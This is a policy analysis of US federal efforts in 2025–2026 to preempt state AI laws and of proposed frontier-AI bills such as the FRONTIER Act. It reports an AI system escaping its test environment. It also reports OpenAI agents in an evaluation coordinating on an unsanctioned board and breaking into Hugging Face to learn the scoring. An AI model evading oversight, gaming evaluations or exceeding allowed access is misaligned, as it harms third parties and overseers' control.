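Trump signed Executive Order 14365 within days of the defense bill negotiators' decision. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and directs several parts of the government to act against state AI laws until Congress adopts one.

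The attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that require AI models to alter truthful outputs or that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The disclosure category could apply to frontier laws, which mostly require disclosures.

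States on the list would lose access to part of their broadband money. The order also directed agencies to consider limiting other grants to states that had no conflicting AI law or that signed a binding agreement not to enforce such a law while receiving the money.

| Step | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | January 10, 2026 | The attorney general created it in January |
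| Commerce Department's list of onerous laws | March 11, 2026 | Still unpublished in late April |
| Conditions on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Delayed; states were still waiting for full guidance on September 30 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | March 11, 2026 | The FTC proposed one on July 1 |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Could not fall due until Commerce published its list |
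| Recommendation for a federal law | None | The White House released it on March 20 |

Jenner & Block noted in April that, without the Commerce list, nobody knew which other state laws the administration might challenge.

The recommendation to Congress was supposed to propose preempting state laws that conflict with the order's policy, with exceptions for:

- child safety;
- data centers and other computing infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms;
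- state governments' own purchase and use of AI;
- other topics that officials might add.

These exceptions restrict only what the White House may ask Congress to preempt, so they do not stop the Justice Department from challenging state laws on the same subjects in court.

### Why an executive order cannot override state law

A president can direct federal officials but cannot make law that binds the states unless the Constitution or a statute grants that power. No statute gives the president a general power to cancel state AI laws. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this argument within days of the signing.

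The order relies on courts, agencies and grants rather than declaring any state law void, and each of these needs a legal basis outside the order. The task force has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law invalidates the state law. An agency can withhold a grant over a state's AI law only if Congress allowed that condition when it created the grant. Cruz's broadband proposal would have put the condition into a statute, but the order can apply it only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

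Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law by issuing formal rules within the authority Congress gave them. The order instead asked the FTC for a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws on AI outputs. A policy statement is weaker than a rule because it only gives the agency's reading of the law, which courts do not have to accept.

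The FTC voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comment on a draft policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FTC argued that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC is right that the FTC cannot do so with a policy statement, but its claim is too broad if it includes formal rules. If a state actually required a company to deceive its customers, a court could find a conflict with the federal statute whether or not the FTC had issued a statement.

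The draft also came late, because by July Colorado had already repealed the law that the FTC used as its example, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

### The lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado's 2024 law would have made companies assess AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending and take steps to prevent discrimination. xAI challenged the law in court on April 9, 2026, and the federal government joined the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law.

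In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it pushed companies to consider race and sex to avoid unequal results, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) also describes the federal complaint as an equal protection case. This argument would be of little use against frontier laws, which do not regulate discrimination.

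No judge decided whether it was correct. On April 27 the court approved an agreement in which Colorado's attorney general promised xAI not to enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on the company's planned request for an injunction. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14.

The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) explains that it drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the detailed impact assessments, but still requires companies to tell people when AI is used in important decisions about them and offer human review. The administration got much of what it wanted, though the lawsuit may not have been the main reason. Colorado had already postponed the old law once, and the replacement reflected the work of a group Polis convened the previous fall.

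A Minnesota law in force from August 1, 2026 prohibits companies from letting users make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI argued in court that the law restricts free speech. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the Justice Department filed a brief on August 18 in which it criticized the law for going further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

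District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law in September, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On October 2, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Minnesota had defended the law partly as a response to AI-generated child sexual abuse material, so the federal government had sided against a state on one of the subjects that Trump ordered the White House to leave out of its preemption proposal.

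Neither case involved a frontier law, but the free speech argument could apply to one. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and other disputed content. An AI developer might similarly argue that a state cannot make it publish opinions about catastrophic risk. States would have a good defense for requiring incident reports, which are mostly factual and go to the government in confidence. Their defense would be less certain for published frameworks and risk assessments, which require more judgment.

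### The broadband money

The order's funding threat applied to about $21 billion in "non-deployment" money, the funds left in the BEAD program after states have paid for new internet connections. On March 6, 2026, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, postponed its guidance on how states could spend the money and which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

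The delay lasted far longer than the agency had suggested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in February that states would still get the money, and in April that guidance would come within two months, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'* (2026). At the end of June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised the guidance "this summer," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

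In September the agency assigned some of the money to a new round of bidding but postponed deciding on its other uses, according to Neenan (2026), in *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*. States were still waiting as of September 30, according to Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

The administration had therefore delayed money for states in general, without clearly penalizing any state for its AI law. That makes the policy a weak incentive, since a state that repealed its AI law could not have counted on getting its money sooner. The threat may still have discouraged some legislators from passing new laws, although Illinois enacted its frontier law while the money was on hold.

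### The White House recommendation and a change of emphasis

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard." EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" the same day. The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

The administration's tone on AI risk changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. In November the Justice Department set up a second AI task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against AI misuse. It will also be the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

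The administration could move toward tougher federal action on AI and still object to state rules. The Justice Department filed its Minnesota brief four months after the Mythos announcement. But an administration that treats advanced AI as a security problem will find it harder to argue that the country needs no frontier rules.

In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Many defenders of state laws also want a federal rule, and object mainly to losing state protections before one exists.

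### Would a pause help Congress act?

The best argument for pausing state AI laws is that legislators make expensive mistakes when they regulate a technology they do not yet understand. Colorado replaced its AI law about seven weeks before the law was due to take effect, so a pause would have spared businesses from preparing for duties that never applied.

Early state laws can also limit Congress's later choices. Once companies have built their compliance programs around California's rules and state agencies have hired staff to enforce them, Congress has to overcome resistance from both to pass a better federal rule. A pause would let Congress study the problem and choose a national approach before that happened.

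This argument supports a short pause much better than the ten years the House approved. If AI changes too fast for state legislators to write good rules, it also changes too fast for Congress to know in 2025 that the country won't need any state rules before 2035. Mythos appeared less than a year after the House vote, and three months later an advanced AI system escaped its developer's testing environment. Under the House text, no state could have enforced a duty to report such an incident, and there was no federal duty to report it.

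Opponents also argue that a pause would remove the pressure on Congress to write a federal rule. Cochrane wrote in the Fox News article *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers* that the House bill would override state protections for a decade while offering no federal guardrails. Companies that prefer no regulation would already have what they wanted, and their allies in the Senate would need only 41 votes to block a federal bill.

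State laws give those companies a reason to negotiate. The 2026 proposals fit this account, since their sponsors paired relief from state rules with federal safety duties, which the 2025 moratorium lacked. However, the security incidents of 2026 also made members of Congress more willing to regulate, so the proposals do not prove it.

Data privacy shows that pressure from state laws does not reliably lead Congress to act. By 2025 about twenty states had passed general privacy laws, starting with California in 2018, and businesses had complained for years about the differences between them. Congress had still not passed a general privacy law, partly because members could not agree on whether it should override state laws.

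Congress could reduce the problem by making a pause short, or by having it start only when federal duties take effect. A one-year pause would force its supporters to seek another vote soon, but they might win that vote without offering anything new, as happened with the ban on internet access taxes. Tying the pause to federal duties is more reliable, because companies would have to accept some regulation before they got relief from state laws.

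## Licensing, duties of care and other kinds of federal rule proposed

The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without giving the federal government any new power over dangerous models. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill that gap. The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on disclosure, the Great American AI Act adds outside audits, and the SAFE AI Act would set a federal floor. Other proposals would have the government test models before release, give developers a legal duty of care, waive existing federal rules, or protect employees who report dangers. The proposals differ most on who decides whether a dangerous model goes on sale.

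Suppose a large developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Two months before the planned release, its testers find that the model can guide a moderately skilled attacker through disabling a regional power grid. The company thinks it can block most, but not all, requests for such help.

Under today's state laws, the company decides whether to release such a model. California requires it to follow its own safety framework, which may or may not rule out the release. The finding also might not count as a catastrophic risk, because the state's definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and here a person would be directing the attack.

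### Studies and voluntary testing

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators from both parties held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. More than 150 executives, researchers, union leaders and advocates took part. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defense spending on AI and left committees to draft rules. It encouraged work on testing methods but proposed no specific duties for frontier developers.

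A House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats reported in December 2024. Its leaders, Jay Obernolte and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, favored small steps, sector by sector. The task force described preemption as a tool Congress could use in several ways, warned that it raised complex legal questions, and recommended a study of existing federal and state rules.

Neither effort led to a general AI law. Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and that spring Obernolte supported the moratorium, well before anyone could have finished such a study. Both task force leaders have since turned to binding rules. Obernolte's are in the Great American AI Act. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to *AI threats confront a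 Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Mollenkamp and Behrmann, 2026).

The Trump administration also chose a voluntary approach. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order calling for the National Security Agency (NSA) to lead a program evaluating the offensive cyber capabilities of frontier models before release. The grid model would be an obvious candidate. NSA specialists know a great deal about how foreign governments attack power systems, and could tell the developer whether its finding would matter in practice. But the developer could decline to take part, or take part and release the model anyway.

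A developer in a hurry is the most likely to refuse to join a voluntary program. Supporters can answer that such a program starts quickly, needs no vote in Congress and gives officials experience they would need to run a mandatory one. Companies also have a reason to cooperate, because the government has other powers. Bullock writes, for example, that the June 12 export control directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. He calls this a de facto licensing regime, and objects that officials improvised it from powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. The grid model's developer would therefore make the initial release decision without knowing whether the government would reverse it.

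### Government testing before release

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a framework under which an independent federal body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose AI models. To qualify, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The body could audit applicants. A company that released a model with weak safeguards would risk losing its license.

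OpenAI's Sam Altman had recommended a licensing agency to the same two senators that May. After a hearing two years later, Cruz counted him among the opponents of heavy regulation.

On September 29, 2025, the senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would start with mandatory testing and let Congress decide about licenses later. They never turned the framework itself into a licensing bill. The Act would give the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up the testing program. The program would test advanced AI systems under classified conditions, using teams of experts who try to defeat a model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks found.

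Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part. The bill also covers developers that have only taken steps to start a training run. Developers would have to give the department the model's code, training data and weights on request. The bill does not exempt small companies or universities. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

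A developer that did not comply could not legally deploy its model, which includes publishing the weights. The fine is at least $1 million a day. A company that ignored the program and kept its model on the market for a year would owe:

365 × $1 million = $365 million, at a minimum.

The fine could deter even a large developer, especially since the bill, unlike California's law, sets no upper limit.

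Yet the bill does not set a standard that a model has to meet. In the grid case, the department would test the model the developer handed over, and its report might confirm that the model could help cause a blackout. The developer would then have taken part in the program, and nothing in the text clearly stops it from releasing the model. The department's main power would be over timing, because it could keep asking for information and the developer could not release the model until it had answered. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and does not specify whether a developer has to wait for the report.

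Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objects that the duty to provide information and the penalty make the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would grow into active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding. The objection about regulation is largely right, and the sponsors would probably not deny it. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including possible licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence, which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

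The funding problem may be more serious. A slow or poorly staffed testing office could hold up harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Opponents of prior approval also worry that large companies could withstand delays better than small ones, and that officials could use the approval process to punish a company they disliked. The Fable case makes the last concern harder to dismiss, but it is also supporters' best reply, because the government has already blocked a model without any statute on frontier AI. The choice may therefore be between a process Congress designs and one officials make up in a crisis.

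In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley told Mollenkamp and Behrmann that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued.

### A duty of care and the power to block a model

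A legal duty of care lets a company make the first decision but holds it responsible if it decides carelessly. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, spent much of 2026 negotiating such a bill. It builds on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress. That earlier bill would have relied on companies to certify their own compliance for the riskiest systems.

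The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so the details come from aides and lobbyists. Under the proposal described in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

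Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added four days later that the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the product, but nobody had explained what would count as reasonable.

American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand used in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A careful person takes a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose that delaying the grid model for three months to improve its safeguards would cost $50 million, and that a successful attack would do $20 billion in damage. If the delay reduces the chance of an attack from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent, the expected benefit is:

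0.004 × $20 billion = $80 million.

The company should wait. But if the delay reduces the chance of a blackout only from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, the expected benefit is $20 million and the company can release the model. No developer can estimate the chance that precisely, so two careful companies could reach opposite decisions, and a court might not know which was right.

The vagueness also has an advantage, because a fixed rule written in 2026 might require safeguards that attackers had learned to defeat by 2027, whereas a duty of care would require developers to update their safeguards. The government's power to demand proof before release also makes this draft stronger than ordinary negligence law, under which victims usually sue after they are harmed.

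That timing matters because lawsuits alone are a weak deterrent against disasters. A company with $10 billion in assets cannot pay for $20 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to prevent the second $10 billion. Compulsory insurance could help, if insurers were willing to sell it. Some members of Congress still want to make suing easier. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025 to apply product liability rules to AI systems. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat offered another draft liability proposal in October 2026.

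If the Senate draft covered the grid model, the company would first decide whether its safeguards were good enough. The commerce secretary could then ask for evidence, send in auditors and perhaps block the release, and a federal judge could overrule the government. Anthropic had no comparable process in the Fable case. The judge would have to assess a technical and possibly classified dispute quickly, though, because a long case would cost the developer months of sales. If the judge wrongly ruled in favor of a company that planned to publish its model's weights, the mistake would be impossible to reverse.

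The draft may not cover this model. Cruz described it as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats," and an attack on a power grid is neither. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to support cyberattacks as well, Rozen reports.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

Cruz had planned a committee vote before the August recess but canceled it to concentrate on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks became more urgent in early September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about AI. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce the bill the following week.

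Cantwell had already raised her concerns publicly by then, as Gold (2026) reported a day later in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. She was not a negotiator, but she had given the negotiators feedback. She wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Stan identified who would run the tests as the main dispute. The national laboratories have more expertise in nuclear weapons, while the Commerce Department already employs AI safety researchers and has closer relations with the companies.

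Republican leaders also disagreed about whether a bill was needed. Thune thought Congress could set guardrails without losing the AI race. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies "can self-police." Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax and argued that the government already had enough power over AI companies, which suggested he might veto new rules.

The talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Cantwell released her own framework for catastrophic risks. She will probably chair the Commerce Committee when Democrats take over the Senate in January, so a new version would probably need her support and that of at least seven Republicans. Stronger testing would help win her over but could lose Republican votes.

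### Waivers from existing federal rules

Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would require less of developers. A company could apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver from a federal regulation that hindered an AI product. The company would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how it would limit them. The agency responsible for the regulation would review the application, normally within 90 days. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

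The approach suits products that older regulations did not anticipate, such as an AI system that helps run a medical device. It is much less relevant to frontier safety. No federal rule requires the developer in the grid case to test its model or withhold it from release, so there would be nothing to waive, and the company would still decide whether to do either. A waiver could matter later if an electric utility wanted to use the model in a way that federal grid security rules did not allow. The agency would then consider only the danger of that use.

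Critics object that the White House office could overrule an expert agency that refused a waiver. An administration eager to promote AI might approve too many waivers, exposing the public to risks it had not agreed to. Cruz's supporters can point out that the waivers are temporary and that companies would have to report harm. Regulators would also learn which rules they could safely drop. Waivers are a reasonable way to update old regulations, but they do not address the complaint that frontier models have too few federal rules.

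### Protection for employees who report dangers

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and Obernolte and Lieu introduced a House version. It would prohibit companies from retaliating against employees and contractors who reported certain AI dangers to the government or to their own managers. A worker fired in retaliation could file a complaint with the Labor Department and later sue in federal court, where remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

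Grassley's bill protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. For this reason, Bullock considers the bill the best model for federal legislation. The draft Great American AI Act protected only reports of violations of federal law, which state laws in California and elsewhere already cover. Trahan's office has indicated it may fix this.

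The difference could determine whether anyone hears about the grid model. Releasing it might be legal, in which case a tester who warned the government would have no violation to report. California's employee protection might not help, because it depends on the state's definition of catastrophic risk. Grassley's bill would protect the tester much better.

The company would still decide whether to release the model, but officials would know more and could ask for a delay or look for a legal power to impose one. Employers may worry that staff will disclose trade secrets or present an ordinary technical disagreement as a danger to the public. The words "substantial and specific" exclude vague fears, and reports to managers or government agencies expose far less than a leak to the press. This proposal would cost developers the least, and it would make most of the others work better, since a regulator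 or court cannot act on a risk that only the company knows about.

### Blackburn's combined bill

Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the moratorium because Congress had not passed federal protections first, released her own proposed protections on March 18, 2026, while running for governor of Tennessee. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) describes a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act.

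The U.S. Senate's draft text, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, has 17 titles. They cover children's online safety, imitations of people's voices, copyright, electricity costs near data centers and federal purchases of AI. Large employers would have to report each quarter how many workers they laid off because of AI. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*, the draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years. That law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

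Two parts are relevant to the grid model. The opening title requires chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, and directs the Federal Trade Commission to set minimum safeguards. But this duty covers harm to the chatbot's users, so it would mostly exclude people who lost power because someone else had used the chatbot. Title VI sets up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program and has nearly the same section headings as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. If its details also match, the developer would have to submit the grid model for testing but could probably still release it afterward.

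The bill covers so many subjects that Senator Marsha Blackburn can offer something to parents, musicians and conservatives who distrust technology companies. In April, when the bill was still a discussion draft, her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) listed supporters from several of these groups. But covering so much also gives every affected industry a reason to oppose the bill. Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* points out that its sponsors present it as deregulation although it contains many new requirements. A bill limited to frontier AI would have fewer opponents but would give its sponsors less to trade for votes.

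### What the proposals would do to state laws

Only the Senate negotiators' draft would clearly override state laws on frontier models.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | None | Signed |
| Licensing framework, 2023 | No override; state attorneys general might share enforcement | Never became a licensing bill |
| Risk Evaluation Act | No preemption clause | Introduced September 2025 and sent to the Commerce Committee |
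| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Blocks enforcement of state laws on certain model risks | Talks at a standstill in late September 2026 |
| SANDBOX Act | None; it waives only federal rules | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Adds to state protections | Introduced May 2025 |
| Blackburn's bill | Leaves generally applicable laws alone; effect on frontier laws unclear | Discussion draft in April 2026 |

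Because the Risk Evaluation Act has no preemption clause, the three state frontier laws would stay in force except where they conflicted with it. Conflicts would probably be rare. The federal test results would be classified and the states require companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but the state laws let companies redact information to protect national security.

It is less clear whether Blackburn's draft would preempt state frontier laws. Her earlier outline, as Mondaq describes it, would have preempted state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The "Preemption" section at the end of the March text does not do this, and provides only that the act does not preempt generally applicable law. That provision would not protect the frontier laws, because they apply specifically to AI. Other titles have their own provisions on state law, and courts could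 still find a conflict. Barnes & Thornburg warns companies against assuming they can drop their state compliance programs, since many state laws on transparency and biased algorithms may survive.

The Senate draft's reach would depend on what the negotiators meant by "certain risks." If they meant only biological and nuclear threats, states could keep enforcing their rules on autonomous cyberattacks and models that escape human control, and developers would have to follow federal rules for some dangers and state rules for others. A broader definition would give companies a single standard, but it could end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place in 2028.

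## What the FRONTIER Act would require of AI developers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would still decide whether to release its model, but the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Every company that trains a frontier model would have to publish a report when it released one and tell the government about serious incidents. Larger companies would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. The largest would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal license, to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

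### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first proposed most of these duties in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they released on June 4, 2026. The draft incorporated text from twelve earlier bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Much of it had little to do with frontier models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes AI lessons in schools, employment forecasts for jobs that AI might affect, higher fines for AI-assisted fraud, and grants for securing open-source software.

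The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, DLA Piper reports. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had also been skeptical of strict requirements for companies. Seven weeks later, on July 23, the sponsors introduced the frontier rules separately as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September.

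The table compares the draft, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), with the House's July text.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | Director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Smallest developers covered | Over $50 million in annual revenue | No minimum |
| Who needs an IVO | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Only the top tier |
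| Separate yearly compliance audit | None; IVOs check compliance | Large developers and above |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The same, plus cyber |
| Emergency orders | None | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Expiry of the frontier duties | After three years | None |

The bill also dropped the draft's plans for CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The draft would have established CAISI in law for three years, put it in charge of licensing IVOs and authorized $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives CAISI's current funding as $15 million. The draft would also have let CAISI charge fees and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

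The July bill does not mention CAISI and authorizes no new money, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers. Yet the new under secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, IVO licensing and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. Congress could fund this work separately, but until then the office might have trouble hiring the experts it needs.

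### The Fable 5 order and the July break-in

Two events between the draft and the bill strengthened the case for emergency powers and faster reporting. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Three days later, the government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

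American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that Anthropic cut off all its users rather than risk breaking the order. The company disputed the government's reasoning. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities (Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after reviewing its security concerns, and users began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc (2026), *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

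The American Action Forum argues that, without a clear statute, neither the government nor developers know how to handle such cases. The FRONTIER Act would set a procedure and time limits for them.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

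When Representative Erin Houchin backed the bill, she cited that week's escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors," according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in within 72 hours if the agents ran on a frontier model. The bill counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, although it does not define the phrase. Federal officials and interested state attorneys general would see the confidential report, but the public would get only a yearly summary of anonymous, combined information. The bill therefore only partly addresses Houchin's concern.

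### Three tiers of developers

A company enters the lowest tier when it trains, or begins to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The "very large" tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Affiliates count toward these totals, and a company's tier can change on the first day of any month.

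Suppose three companies have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $20 million | $600 million | Frontier developer | Transparency and incident reports |
| Birch | $900 million | $4 billion | Large | Alder's duties, plus a safety framework, yearly audit and registration |
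| Cedar | $30 billion | $45 billion | Very large | Birch's duties, plus an IVO |

A developer must meet both financial tests to reach the upper tiers, which leaves a gap. If Alder spent $12 billion on AI but had only $20 million in revenue, perhaps because it used a powerful model for its own research and sold almost nothing, it would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report critical safety incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit. It might never have to publish a transparency report either, since those are due only when a developer makes a model available to others. Congress could close this gap by basing the upper tiers on AI spending alone.

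Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, defended the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators. The test would spare them even without the revenue condition, because few small companies can spend $1 billion on AI in three years.

### Safety frameworks

Birch and Cedar would have to publish a safety framework within a year of the bill becoming law, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. The framework would cover much the same topics as those required by the state laws, including tests for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased weights. The companies would also have similar duties to follow the framework, review it every year and justify significant changes.

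The state laws differ from the bill mainly by letting each company choose its own standards. Under the bill, the under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year, so a company might not be able to satisfy the law with vague commitments. How much this improved safety would depend on the under secretary's rules, which could require specific tests or do little more than repeat the headings in the bill.

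The bill omits the June draft's separate item on managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades its developer's oversight. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk still covers a developer's own use of a model, so the under secretary could restore the requirement. Leaving this to an official's discretion is odd after the July break-in.

### Transparency and incident reports

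All three companies would have to publish a transparency report before or when they released a new frontier model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output, along with any assessments of catastrophic risk made under the company's framework. A company would have to publish another report if it changed a released model enough to require a new risk assessment, for example by publishing the weights.

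Alder's report could be thin. The bill requires only large developers to have a framework, so Alder might have no such assessments to publish.

Developers could remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but would have to explain the removals and send the under secretary an unredacted copy. They could not knowingly make false statements in the report, with the same good-faith exception as in the state laws.

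Four kinds of events count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, under the same conditions as in the state laws.

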